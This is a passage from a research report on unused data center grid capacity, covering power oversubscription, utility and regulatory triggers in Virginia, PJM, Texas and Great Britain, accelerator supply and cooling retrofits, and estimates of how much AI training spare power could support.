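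*Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) addresses peak power more directly. It considers a server whose eight accelerators could draw 750 W each, or 6,000 W in total, and caps the group at 4,800 W. Any one accelerator can still use more than an equal share when others use less. Budgeting 4,800 W instead of 6,000 W for each group would leave enough power for a quarter more accelerators.

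The largest claims come from a vendor. Nvidia sells DSX MaxLPS, a set of tools for fitting more of its accelerators into a fixed power supply. Its software, still in developer preview, tracks how much power each rack uses and lends the unused part to other racks. Nvidia published these results from its own inference tests:

| Nvidia system (72 accelerators per rack) | Standard power budget per rack | Budget with MaxLPS | Extra racks |
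|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 125 kW | 90 kW | 39% |
| Vera Rubin, the newer generation | 136 kW | 101 kW | 35% |

Nvidia says the accelerators kept the same throughput, and it projects up to 40% more Vera Rubin accelerators at sites that plan for the system from the start. The gain depends on the operator's starting power budget. Meta's 49.2 kW racks hold 36 accelerators each, so Meta already budgets only 98.4 kW per 72 accelerators for training. Moving from 98.4 kW to Nvidia's 90 kW would make room for about 9% more. Meta's racks have different processors and network cards, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the largest operators have already achieved much of the gain Nvidia advertises.

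Nvidia also acknowledges that the savings are smaller for training. It says a site that begins with mostly training work will fit fewer racks at first and can add more as it shifts toward inference. The site needs the floor space, cooling and network capacity for those racks from the start.

Some of Nvidia's other savings come from cooling. In its example of a 100 MW site, only 60 MW goes to useful AI work. Another 20 MW goes to cooling and other overhead, 10 MW is lost in the racks, and 10 MW is unavailable because of failures, restarts and saving progress. The 20 MW implies a PUE of 1.25, well above the 1.145 that Smith and colleagues estimate for facilities serving AI, so the typical AI site probably has less cooling power to recover than Nvidia's example.

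### Do AI sites run close to their limits?

The evidence that AI sites run near their limits is strongest for training. *Lit Silicon* (2025), a study of how uneven heating slows accelerators, treats it as established that training uses nearly all the power provided for it. Microsoft's 97% is the best direct measurement, and Meta's methods support the same conclusion. At its training site, Meta allocates about 8% more power to computing equipment than a plan without oversubscription would, caps the chips' power at an efficient level, and then adjusts the caps to use the remainder. A site managed this way should have very little unused power at the racks, although its accelerators run below their rated power.

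Most of the evidence for a useful margin comes from inference and from servers budgeted at their full rated power. Inference already accounts for most AI computing. Smith and colleagues estimate that training used about 35% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024, and they expect that share to fall to 20% by 2030. If Microsoft's peak figures for training and inference applied to the 2030 mix, AI servers would peak at about 83% of the power allocated to them. Most of that margin would be at inference sites, though, and the campuses that train the largest models would have much less.

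An outside analyst can reasonably assume about 20% spare power among inference servers and 3% among training servers, unless the operator is known to cap its accelerators or oversubscribe already. Adding the gains from newer tools to the measured margin would count some of the same power twice.

These margins apply only to power the operator has already allocated to running servers, which is a fraction of what the grid contract allows. At the example site, the operator budgets 63 MW of the 100 MW contract for running servers and their normal cooling. The table shows the site's peak power if all those servers did one kind of AI work, assuming that cooling power rises and falls with server power.

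| | Inference (79% peak) | Training (97% peak) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded peak | 50 MW | 61 MW |
| Unused contract capacity | 50 MW | 39 MW |

Switching these servers from inference to training could therefore raise the site's peak by about 11 MW without installing anything. Of the 39 MW still unused, 37 MW is outside the running servers' budget, mostly in the empty halls and the reserve. A campus built for a single large training cluster might have no empty halls, and the reserve would then make up most of the remaining unused capacity.

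## Which increases in load need a new request or filing?

An operator generally needs a new request only if its demand would exceed its contract capacity or the utility would have to change its own equipment to serve the load. When the example site switches from inference to training, its peak rises from 50 MW to 61 MW, which is within its 100 MW contract and doesn't require the utility to change its equipment. The operator may still have smaller duties, such as telling the utility in advance or meeting technical standards for large computing loads. These duties vary by state and country, and U.S. regulators are rewriting many of them.

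### Requests, notices and filings

A data center operator may have to ask its utility for more capacity, tell the utility about a change in load, or report to a regulator. These are separate duties, though discussions of data center growth often treat them as one.

| Duty | Who acts | Usual trigger | At a site with a 100 MW contract and a 50 MW peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for more capacity | The data center asks its utility | Demand would exceed the contract, or the utility's equipment is too small | Growing past 100 MW |
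| Notice of a change in load | The data center tells its utility | A large change in equipment or operations, where the contract or the utility's terms require notice | Possibly, when growing from 50 MW to 80 MW |
| Filing with a regulator or grid operator | Usually the utility | A change in rates, load forecasts or transmission needs | The utility may add the growth to its forecast |

A request starts a study that can end in a refusal, a long wait or a bill for new lines. A notice may be just a letter to the utility's account manager, and the utility normally can't use it to withdraw power it has already promised. The utility handles most filings. A data center that buys electricity from a local utility is a retail customer, so state regulators set the terms of its service.

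The service agreement between the customer and the utility sets the legal limit on how many megawatts the customer may draw, but other documents also apply. Dominion Energy (2025) supplies electricity only under its general terms, rate schedules and agreement forms, which are on file with Virginia's utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission. Anyone can therefore read the prices and the blank agreement form, but a customer's signed agreement is usually private.

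A data center that draws more power than its agreement allows is in breach of contract. The utility can typically charge for the excess, refuse to supply it, or disconnect the customer if its equipment is in danger.

Growth below the contract limit may still require notice. Many U.S. utilities require customers to tell them before adding a large amount of equipment, so that they can check their transformers and meters, and this could cover a new hall full of servers. The amount of growth that triggers the requirement varies, and a private service agreement can add its own conditions. An outsider therefore can't assume that an operator may fill a building without telling its utility. It is safer to assume that the utility may know but that no public record will show it.

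### Contracts that grow in steps

Many large contracts include a ramp schedule, which limits the load at first and raises the contract capacity in steps as the data center fills. The combined contract capacity in Dominion's signed agreements with data centers rises this way.

A ramp schedule makes the date important. Suppose a site has signed for 100 MW in four yearly steps of 25 MW and reaches a peak of 40 MW in its second year:

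| Year | Contract capacity | Recorded peak | Unused contract capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 MW | 15 MW | 10 MW |
| 2 | 50 MW | 40 MW | 10 MW |
| 3 | 75 MW | 50 MW | 25 MW |
| 4 | 100 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |

In its second year, the site had 10 MW to spare, not the 60 MW someone would infer from the final figure alone. To draw 60 MW that year, the operator would have to ask the utility to bring a later step forward, and the utility might not have finished the lines or substation needed for that step. After the fourth year, the operator could add 50 MW without a new request.

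Load growth that follows an agreed ramp schedule needs no new request because the utility approved it when it signed the contract. A monitor who treats rising load as evidence of an unreported expansion would flag many sites that are following their schedules.

### Dominion's triggers and minimum payments

A tariff can tie new terms to capacity instead of demand, as Dominion Energy's GS-1 schedule for small businesses does. Dominion sets a minimum demand, the least a customer pays for, when an existing customer without a contracted minimum requests more capacity and expects its load to exceed 500 kW. The minimum is at least 70% of the rating of the transformer the customer needs, which is 700 kVA for a 1,000 kVA transformer.

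Dominion's GS-1 customers with an older contracted minimum can increase their demand without changing that minimum until their load outgrows the transformer and Dominion has to replace it. Data centers are too large for GS-1, and the schedules that apply to them may have different triggers. But the same logic often applies to large customers, because a utility's costs rise mainly when it has to build something.

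Virginia has created a new class, GS-5, for electricity customers with a demand of 25 MW or more, effective January 1, 2027, according to the Virginian Review's *SCC creates new class for large-scale energy users* (2025). These customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted distribution and transmission demand (the wires) and 60% of their contracted generation demand (the power plants). Contracts last 14 years, including an optional ramp of up to four years.

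The table applies these minimums to the example site as if it were a GS-5 customer, assuming that Dominion bills for the recorded peak or the minimum, whichever is higher.

| | 100 MW contract, 50 MW peak | 100 MW contract, 80 MW peak | 80 MW contract, 50 MW peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for wires (85%) | 85 MW | 85 MW | 68 MW |
| Minimum for generation (60%) | 60 MW | 60 MW | 48 MW |
| Billed for wires | 85 MW | 85 MW | 68 MW |
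| Billed for generation | 60 MW | 80 MW | 50 MW |

If the site raised its peak from 50 MW to 80 MW, its demand charge for wires wouldn't change. Its billed demand for generation would rise by only 20 MW, because the minimum it already pays for would cover the first 10 MW of growth. The operator would still pay for the extra energy, but training servers could run on this spare capacity at a lower cost per megawatt than at a site already using its minimum.

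The operator could also save money by giving up capacity. GS-5 allows a 20% cut after 36 months' notice, which would take the example site from 100 MW to 80 MW. With a 50 MW peak, the site would then pay for 17 MW less wires capacity and 10 MW less generation capacity.

GS-5 will do little at first to shrink the gap at existing data centers, because it mainly affects customers that sign service agreements from 2027 onward, and existing customers generally keep their old terms. Expansions are harder to classify. An existing data center that needed a new agreement to get more capacity might have to move to GS-5 and accept the minimum payments. An operator that expected this would have good reason to use all the capacity in its old contract before asking for more.

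### Federal rules and the word "new"

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale electricity sales, while the states regulate sales to retail customers such as data centers. In October 2025, the Energy Department told FERC to consider common rules for connecting large loads. According to FERC's summary of the proposal, "large" generally meant demand above 20 MW.

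FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, made the preliminary finding that PJM's rules appear unfair because they lack a clear process for studying large loads. It suggested defining a large load as a customer that meets all of these conditions:

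- it is a new commercial or industrial customer;
- it is on a single site, behind one or more connection points;
- its peak load is at least 50 MW;
- it connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts;
- it doesn't share its connection with a power plant.

Read literally, the definition leaves out every data center that is already a customer, even one that grows from 60 MW to 200 MW. But elsewhere FERC described the order's scope more broadly. It said the order covers "new, modified, or additional" transmission service for large loads, requests to change the point where the grid delivers power to a large load, and large loads that a utility includes in its reported load growth.

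The last case matters most for growth under an existing contract. Utilities in PJM commonly buy network service, which covers all their customers' demand together, and they report how much they expect that demand to grow. If a data center filled its empty halls, the added load could therefore enter the federal process through its utility's forecast, without the data center filing anything itself.

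These passages can reasonably be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the word "new" in the definition limits everything else, so the added procedures apply only to large customers that haven't connected yet. On the broad reading, they also apply to existing sites that need modified or additional transmission service. Neither reading clearly covers a site that stays within its contract and needs no change in transmission service, though the broad reading would cover some of those sites if their utility reported the growth.

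FERC also wrote that it didn't intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, which favors leaving current contracts alone. The definition isn't final, because FERC invited PJM to propose its own.

The order could affect existing sites more through operating rules than through the study process. FERC was concerned that PJM's rules don't require hourly load forecasts or live power readings for large loads, limit how fast those loads may change, or let PJM disconnect them remotely in an emergency. Such requirements would be continuing duties for the transmission customer, usually the utility. If PJM applied them to data centers that are already connected, a site could have to report rising demand every day without ever requesting more capacity. FERC raised the possibility of these requirements only for loads that meet its eventual definition, so the meaning of "new" matters here too.

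### What PJM has proposed

PJM has no queue for new loads. A data center deals with its utility, which deals with PJM. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), PJM relies on utilities to submit large additions for its long-term forecast, and 12 utilities presented proposals in September. PJM then estimates how likely each project is to go ahead.

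PJM's proposed threshold for this process applies to added load. In a January letter, the Board of PJM (2026) proposed to define a large load addition as an individual addition of at least 50 MW at one connection point. A 30 MW expansion would fall below that threshold whether the site was new or old. A 60 MW expansion would exceed it, but the utility might already have included the site's full contracted load in an earlier forecast. In that case, filling the site would only bring actual demand closer to the figure PJM was already using.

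Technical conditions follow a different test. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) reports that on July 22, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission system, the largest such transfer in PJM's history. Suddenly losing that much load can push voltage and frequency out of range for everyone else on the grid. PJM therefore wants large computing loads to stay connected during brief disturbances, an ability called ride-through.

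PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated September 1, shows how such a rule could apply to a growing site. It covers computing loads that connect at 100 kilovolts or more and add up to at least 50 MW. A site would have to stay connected for at least the following times when its supply voltage fell:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
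|---|---|
| 90% to 110% | Continuous |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The site could draw less power during a voltage dip, but would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier draw within two seconds after the voltage recovered. Many data centers would need new settings on their backup power supplies, and some might need new equipment.

The draft applied to new sites and to "material modifications" of existing ones. A modification would be material if it brought the site's total load to 50 MW or more, or if PJM and the transmission owner decided it was material for another reason. Unused contract capacity would not affect the result, so a site with a 100 MW contract that grew from 45 MW to 55 MW could have to meet the ride-through standard without having requested more capacity.

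The draft didn't define "modified". Building a new hall would probably count. Replacing old servers with accelerators in an existing hall is less certain to count, although it could raise the load by the same amount. Because the test is open-ended, PJM and the transmission owner could treat the replacement as material, but they would first have to know about it.

PJM sent its proposal to FERC on November 16 and asked for it to take effect on January 16, 2027. According to PJM Inside Lines, the requirements would apply to both existing and new computing loads of at least 50 MW. PJM already serves around 10 GW of these loads. Existing sites would have a year to comply, or a year from the start of commercial operation if that is later.

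The proposal doesn't limit how quickly a site's demand may rise or fall, but PJM intends to develop such limits later. They would matter more for training than for most other work, because the accelerators in a large run raise and lower their power draw at the same time. An operator with enough contract capacity for a run could then still have to smooth its power draw, for example with batteries.

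The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, also sent FERC a proposal on computing loads in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A data center in PJM could eventually face requirements from its utility, PJM and NERC for the same load.

### Unsettled proposals for connection and tracking

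In August, PJM proposed an interim service for large loads that lack matching new power plants, along with a Large Load Registry (Data Center Frontier, *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*). In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for these loads, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The registry's future is unclear because it was meant to support the interim service.

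The Energy Department wants better tracking of projects for a different reason, which is to assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers. It told FERC in a filing that continuously tracking whether a project starts, shrinks or is cancelled would help do this, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). Tracking a project only until it opens would show little about later growth within its contract, but tracking its load for as long as it operates would show much more and would also help match costs to use.

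FERC gave the grid operators 60 days to answer its June orders and offered to pause the cases for up to 90 more. Major operators filed on November 16. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes sweeping changes that differ by region. PJM proposed to study requests for large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on loads that bring their own power plants, flexible loads, and cost transparency.

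FERC had suggested that a study take no more than 60 to 90 days. A study that short would reduce the head start that spare capacity gives an operator over competitors that have to apply, but it wouldn't shorten construction.

No federal rule in force at the start of December 2026 requires a data center to file with FERC just because its demand rises within its contract. The November proposals could add technical requirements for existing sites, though FERC could change the proposals before they take effect.

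### Texas and Senate Bill 6

ERCOT's grid in Texas is largely outside FERC's control, so the state writes its own connection rules. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, required the state's Public Utility Commission to set standards for large loads. The standards apply to customers that request a new or expanded interconnection if the total load at one site would exceed 75 MW, or a lower threshold if the commission finds one necessary.

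The law covers existing sites more clearly than FERC's suggested definition does, because it includes expansions and counts total load. A data center with a 60 MW connection that asked for 80 MW would be covered, even though it was adding only 20 MW. But the same standards wouldn't apply to a data center that grew from a 50 MW peak to 100 MW on an existing 100 MW connection, because it wouldn't need to expand that connection.

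Customers that fall under the standards must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or drop the project. These requirements target speculative projects and duplicate requests, and they give regulators little information about servers an operator adds behind an existing connection.

Senate Bill 6 also requires large loads that connect after 2025 to be able to reduce their demand when ERCOT orders emergency power cuts. This condition on operating the site is separate from the duty to request capacity.

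ERCOT's permission to energize adds another limit in practice. Large loads in ERCOT's records have approval for a stated number of megawatts, and the operator of a partly approved campus has to get the rest approved before using it. A site can have a signed agreement for 200 MW but permission to draw only 100 MW, so its immediately usable spare capacity is 100 MW minus its recorded peak.

The effect of these rules depends on the meaning of "expanded interconnection". The term plainly covers a larger connection to the grid, but it is less clear whether it covers a customer that keeps the same connection and builds more transformers on its own side of the meter. The most natural reading is that it doesn't, because the customer asks the utility for nothing new. The utility may still want to study the change if the new load behaves differently from the old one, for example if a training cluster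 replaces ordinary servers.

### How the thresholds treat growing sites

The table compares two existing data centers that increase their load without exceeding their contracts, one from 45 MW to 55 MW and the other from 100 MW to 160 MW. Both connect at high voltage.

| Rule | Test | 45 MW to 55 MW | 100 MW to 160 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's suggested definition | New customer of 50 MW or more | Not covered | Not covered |
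| PJM Board's forecasting definition | Addition of 50 MW or more at one connection point | Not covered | Covered, unless the forecast already includes the load |
| PJM's September ride-through draft | Total computing load of 50 MW or more | Covered once it reaches 50 MW | Already covered at 100 MW |
| Dominion's GS-5 | Demand of 25 MW or more, mainly under agreements signed from 2027 | Generally keeps old terms | Generally keeps old terms |
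| Senate Bill 6 connection standards | New or expanded connection with a total load above 75 MW | Not covered | Not covered without an expanded connection |

This comparison covers only the rules' wording, since no single site would face all of them. FERC and PJM don't set ERCOT's connection standards, and GS-5 applies only to Dominion's customers in Virginia. Still, a 60 MW increase could go ahead under most of these tests without a new connection request, while a 10 MW increase could trigger a technical standard.

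### Great Britain's booked capacity

Data centers in Great Britain book a maximum import capacity with their network company. They can increase their demand up to that limit without a new application, but they have to apply to raise the limit. Larger business customers on the distribution network pay a daily charge for the capacity they book, whether or not they use it, and a higher rate if they exceed it.

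The energy regulator, Ofgem, has focused its connection reforms on the queue of projects waiting to join the grid, where developers with no firm plans can hold places that others could use. Stricter tests for those projects would free capacity reserved by developers who haven't connected yet, but wouldn't reduce what working data centers reserve, even though the typical site in southeast England reserves five times its average draw.

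Reclaiming capacity from connected customers is harder. Low average use doesn't show that the capacity is idle, and these customers have been paying for it. Ofgem has not yet settled how far it will go in taking back their booked capacity. For now, the daily charge is the clearest pressure on them to give it up.

### Will customers use the spare capacity or give it up?

A utility that builds a line for a 100 MW data center recovers the cost over many years. FERC warned that if the site draws only 50 MW, other customers may have to cover part of that cost. Regulators therefore want large customers to make minimum payments that cover unused capacity, which moves the risk back to the data center. Kansas has a similar plan for its large loads, but its regulator told FERC that a state plan can't protect customers from the cost of regional lines built for loads that never arrive.

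Minimum payments make idle capacity more expensive, but operators may still keep it because a year's delay could cost an AI company far more in deferred revenue. A landlord with empty halls and no tenants is more likely to give up capacity because of the payments than a company that expects to need more accelerators next year.

The timing also limits the effect. A customer that signed a GS-5 agreement in January 2027 and immediately gave notice to reduce it would have to wait until January 2030 before the reduction took effect. Customers with older agreements generally don't face the new minimums, and their sites are the ones that already have the equipment and the unused capacity.

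Customers could still shrink the gap by giving up capacity, which would leave the utility with an amended agreement for a smaller amount. They could also install more servers, which would raise their demand without changing the contract. New minimum payments encourage both. These payments are intended to make customers' requests more accurate, but they could also encourage some growth that never appears in a new request.

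## What besides grid capacity would extra training need?

The equipment at the example site could carry another 30 MW, but the operator can't use that power for training without accelerators. Meta runs about 83,000 accelerators on 150 MW, and at that ratio 30 MW would power about 16,600. They would need cooling that many older halls lack, and a large training run would also need a fast network connecting them. Even with all of this, the operator might earn more by using the power for something else.

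### Who has the accelerators?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate counts chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

An order of 16,600 accelerators is small for these companies. Even if each accelerator were equivalent to three H100s, the order would equal about 2% of the 2.3 million H100-equivalents that Meta owned at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

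The world's chip supply is also large compared with the unused power in any one region. The global stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 GW, and at that ratio the chips sold in 2025 would need about 15 GW. In principle, about four months of those sales could use the 4.7 GW that data centers have contracted from Dominion but don't use.

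In practice, those chips already have buyers, and newcomers face a tight market. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting accelerators rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Buyers also have to wait for installation. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to bring delivered hardware into service in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Depending on the delay assumed, 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025.

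A bank or a colocation company with half-empty data halls would probably run short of accelerators before it ran short of power. The largest AI companies are more likely to run short of power and finished buildings first.

### How visible are chip purchases?

Outside analysts can identify who owns most chips, but not where most of them are housed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to specific owners. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total.

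The ownership estimates come from company accounts, analysts' research and press reports, and are most reliable for the biggest buyers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and analysts divide that half among them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China and attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

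Purchase records can show that a company has enough chips for a large training run, but they rarely show where it put them. Analysts would probably not notice a hyperscaler's order for 16,600 accelerators, because it is smaller than the uncertainty in their estimates.

### Idle and reserved accelerators

Many accelerators in service do little work. TechRadar's *5% utilization is a math fail* describes data from Cast AI, which sells software for managing computing clusters. Accelerators in companies' clusters were busy only 5% of the time on average, and the best-run organization reached 49% on its H200s. Cast AI profits from selling a remedy for low utilization, and its data don't cover the large clusters where AI companies train their models.

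Accelerators can sit idle while they are reserved. University of Chicago's *Utilization* reports that the scheduling software on a cluster there had assigned 77.7% of the available accelerator hours to jobs, but it doesn't record whether the chips were computing during those hours. A cloud company can also sell all its accelerators while its customers leave many of them idle. Customers keep idle chips because replacing them takes a long time, much as colocation tenants lease more power than they use.

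Idle accelerators already have power, cooling and rack space, so using them for training would need no construction. But they are hard to combine into one large run because they are split into small groups held by many customers.

### Cooling and rack density

The newest AI racks need far more power and cooling than most existing halls can provide to a single rack. Bizo (2025), in *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, rates an air-cooled rack with four servers of eight accelerators each at about 41 kW. Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 rack, which holds 72 accelerators, has a maximum of 132 kW.

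Ordinary racks draw much less power than those used for AI training. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common rack density has been 4 to 5 kW for more than a decade. Only 24% of operators had any rack of 30 kW or more, up from 19% a year earlier. More than a quarter of respondents worked in data centers over 15 years old.

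Suppose an older hall has 1 MW for 200 racks of 5 kW each. That is enough for seven GB200 racks in total, but each row of 20 racks has only 100 kW, which is too little for one. The operator could instead install H100 servers, which are air-cooled and rated at 10.2 kW each. About 98 would fit within the power limit if each used the power allotted to about two ordinary racks. That avoids a major retrofit, but Meta found that H100s deliver about half as much performance per watt as GB200s, so the same power would support about half as much training.

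Training also needs a larger safety margin than ordinary work. According to Bizo, planners usually assume ordinary servers will draw 25% to 50% less than their rated power. Large training clusters can briefly draw more than their rating, and he suggests allowing 10% to 15% above it. With that margin, a 1 MW supply could carry only 0.87 to 0.91 MW of training equipment at its rated power, unless the operator caps or smooths the equipment's draw, as Meta does. Backup generators may also struggle if the load repeatedly jumps from half of a site's capacity to more than 80% within a second and then falls back.

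### What a retrofit involves

Air can't carry heat away from the densest racks fast enough, so they need direct liquid cooling, which pipes coolant to the processors. Adding it to an existing hall can require new pipes, power distribution and cable routes, and sometimes stronger floors. If the building stays open during the work, the operator has to go hall by hall, move customers' servers out of the way and protect the remaining servers from leaks, dust and power cuts.

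Researchers at UC Davis compared seven cooling methods and concluded that full direct liquid cooling is impractical for most existing facilities. It can fit about 15 times as much computing into the same floor space as air cooling, but it needs special servers, extensive plumbing and a large upfront investment. For older buildings, they recommend hybrid systems, which cool the processors with liquid and everything else with air and are only moderately difficult to install.

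Cost estimates for retrofits vary widely. STL Partners' *The hidden economics of liquid-cooled data centre retrofits* estimates about $2 million per MW, compared with $11 million or more for new liquid-cooled capacity. The $2 million figure leaves out lost rent, downtime and moving customers, and Airedale, a cooling company, supported the article. GIXtools' *Moving AI workloads off the cloud?*, a trade article, estimates $4 million to $8 million per MW for a retrofit.

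Even the higher estimate may be acceptable to a company that needs computing power urgently, because Vadhan and colleagues estimate that a year's delay could defer more than $10 million in revenue per MW. A retrofit is harder to justify for a landlord without a tenant. STL Partners modeled a 60 MW site and found that a retrofit would break even with a rent increase of about 15% if a major tenant had already committed, and about 28% if none had.

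STL Partners gives no typical duration for a conversion. The time needed depends heavily on whether the hall is empty, because the operator must first move any servers already there. Across the industry, Uptime Institute (2025) found that most operators still relied on air cooling and were adopting direct liquid cooling gradually. Uptime Institute (2026) found that 70% of operators said they planned high-density construction or upgrades within 12 months. They most often gave ordinary business software as the reason, so many of these projects may not suit the densest AI racks.

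A retrofit can also let a site run more computers without drawing more power. At a site drawing 50 MW, improving PUE from the national average to the average for AI data centers would free about 9 MW for computers. An old building probably wouldn't reach the efficiency of a new one, so the gain would usually be smaller.

### Why one large block is worth more than scattered megawatts

The accelerators in a training run have to exchange results at every step, so slow connections hold up the whole run. MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements lists this need for high bandwidth as one of the features that make large-scale training stand out. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development.)

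Suppose two buildings each hold half of a training cluster, and each can complete a step in one second. If they have to exchange results after every step, and the exchange takes two seconds over their shared link, each step takes three seconds. The two buildings together would then do only two-thirds as much work as one building alone.

The developer could reduce the delay by exchanging results between the buildings less often. With an exchange after every ten steps, those steps would take 12 seconds, and the two buildings together would do about 1.7 times as much work as one. But the two copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, so some of the extra computing might not improve the model.

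Koopmanschap and Barten expect such low-bandwidth methods to make limits on training harder to enforce, because a run could use smaller or more widely spread facilities. A single large block of power is more valuable for training than the same power split across sites, but this advantage may shrink as the methods improve.

At the example site, the 10 MW in finished halls is the only large block ready to use. At Meta's ratio, it could power about 5,500 accelerators. Another 17 MW is scattered among running racks, and the 20 MW of reserve capacity is spread across four power units, about 5 MW on each.

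Scattered power is more useful for inference than for training, because one server or rack can often answer a request by itself. An operator could install inference servers wherever there is room and keep its large, well-connected clusters for training.

### Competition for spare power

By 2026, the largest cloud companies could sell almost any computing capacity they had ready. In July, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company wouldn't be able to meet all of that year's demand even after spending about $220 billion, and he expected the same in 2027 (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). In October, he said Amazon's cloud capacity was sold out for 2026, largely sold out for 2027 and partly sold out for 2028 (The Information, *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*).

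Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also said in October that demand exceeded supply. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft spent less than analysts expected that quarter, partly because other companies delivered capacity late.

Gartner (2026), a research company, identifies power availability as the limit on AI capacity. It forecasts that data centers will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, an average draw of about 64 GW, and puts their "power demand" at 132 GW. If the second figure means the capacity of their equipment or contracts, data centers use only about half of the power they have, and existing ones have a large amount of unused power even though new projects face a shortage.

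The property company CBRE found in early 2026 that only 0.3% of data center space in Northern Virginia was vacant, according to TechInformed. CBRE counts leased space as occupied however little power the tenant draws. An AI company could therefore find almost nothing to rent there even though Dominion's data center customers leave more than half of their contracted power unused.

High demand makes it more expensive to hold power in reserve for an unannounced training run, because the same power could support servers that earn money. It also encourages operators to fill their unused contract capacity quickly, mostly with ordinary commercial work. Operators outside the AI industry face less pressure to do this. Donnellan and colleagues note that most of the operators they surveyed already have enough power for their near-term plans.

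### Empty buildings waiting for power

An empty data center may have no spare power. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) describes two vacant buildings in Santa Clara, California, each planned for 48 MW. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure sought approval for the other in 2021. Both were still waiting for full power in November 2025 because the city's utility couldn't yet supply it. The utility planned to finish a $450 million upgrade in 2028.

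These buildings show a shortage of supply, even though their meters would register almost nothing. Both developers have agreements with the utility, but the grid can't yet deliver most of the power. Subtracting each building's meter reading from its planned 48 MW would therefore wrongly suggest that the two had almost 96 MW of unused contract capacity. Much of the equipment may also have been missing. Digital Realty told the reporters that an empty shell accounts for only 20% to 25% of a data center's final construction cost.

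### Switching existing accelerators to training

A company could also increase its training without adding accelerators by switching chips from other work. MIRI notes that most chips used to run AI models can also train them. Training accounts for only about a third of AI servers' power use, so in principle most of these servers could be switched to it.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned much of the rest but used it for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI also notes that Google rents many of its chips to other companies, so its own lab can't use them.

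If OpenAI had switched 10% of its computing power from inference to training at the end of 2025, it would have reassigned about 170,000 H100-equivalents on 190 MW of data center capacity. The 190 MW is almost four times the example site's entire unused contract capacity, and OpenAI would have needed no new chips, halls or grid connections.

The contract may stay the same even when the data center's user changes. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The chips and grid connection stayed in place, while Anthropic took control of the work.

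Switching servers from inference to training has practical limits. The servers may lack the fast connections that a large run needs, and some newer chips designed only for inference would probably train models inefficiently or not at all. A company that switched would also lose revenue from the customers those servers had supported. It could reduce that loss by moving inference to new servers that run on small, scattered pockets of unused power, which would free a well-connected cluster for a large training run.

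How much a large training run changes a site's power draw depends on what the accelerators were doing before. Switching from inference raises the peak, as it did at the example site, but combining a cluster's many small training jobs into one large run might barely change it.

Unused contract capacity limits how much load a site can add without requesting more, but it doesn't limit how much training the site can do, because existing accelerators could switch to training. An estimate based on spare megawatts covers only the training a company could add while those accelerators kept doing their current work. An upper bound on all possible training would have to start with the number of accelerators in operation, about 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

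## How much training could the unused power supply?

A data center with 55 MW of unused contract capacity could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in 90 days on Nvidia H100s, and about twice that on the GB200s that Meta installed. The H100 figure is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, and it roughly equals the threshold in California's law. It is less than a tenth of what the largest runs of 2026 probably used. These estimates count only training added on unused power while existing servers keep doing their current work.

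### From megawatts to FLOP

The conversion takes one line:

training FLOP = (unused power ÷ PUE ÷ power per accelerator) × operations per second × fraction achieved × seconds

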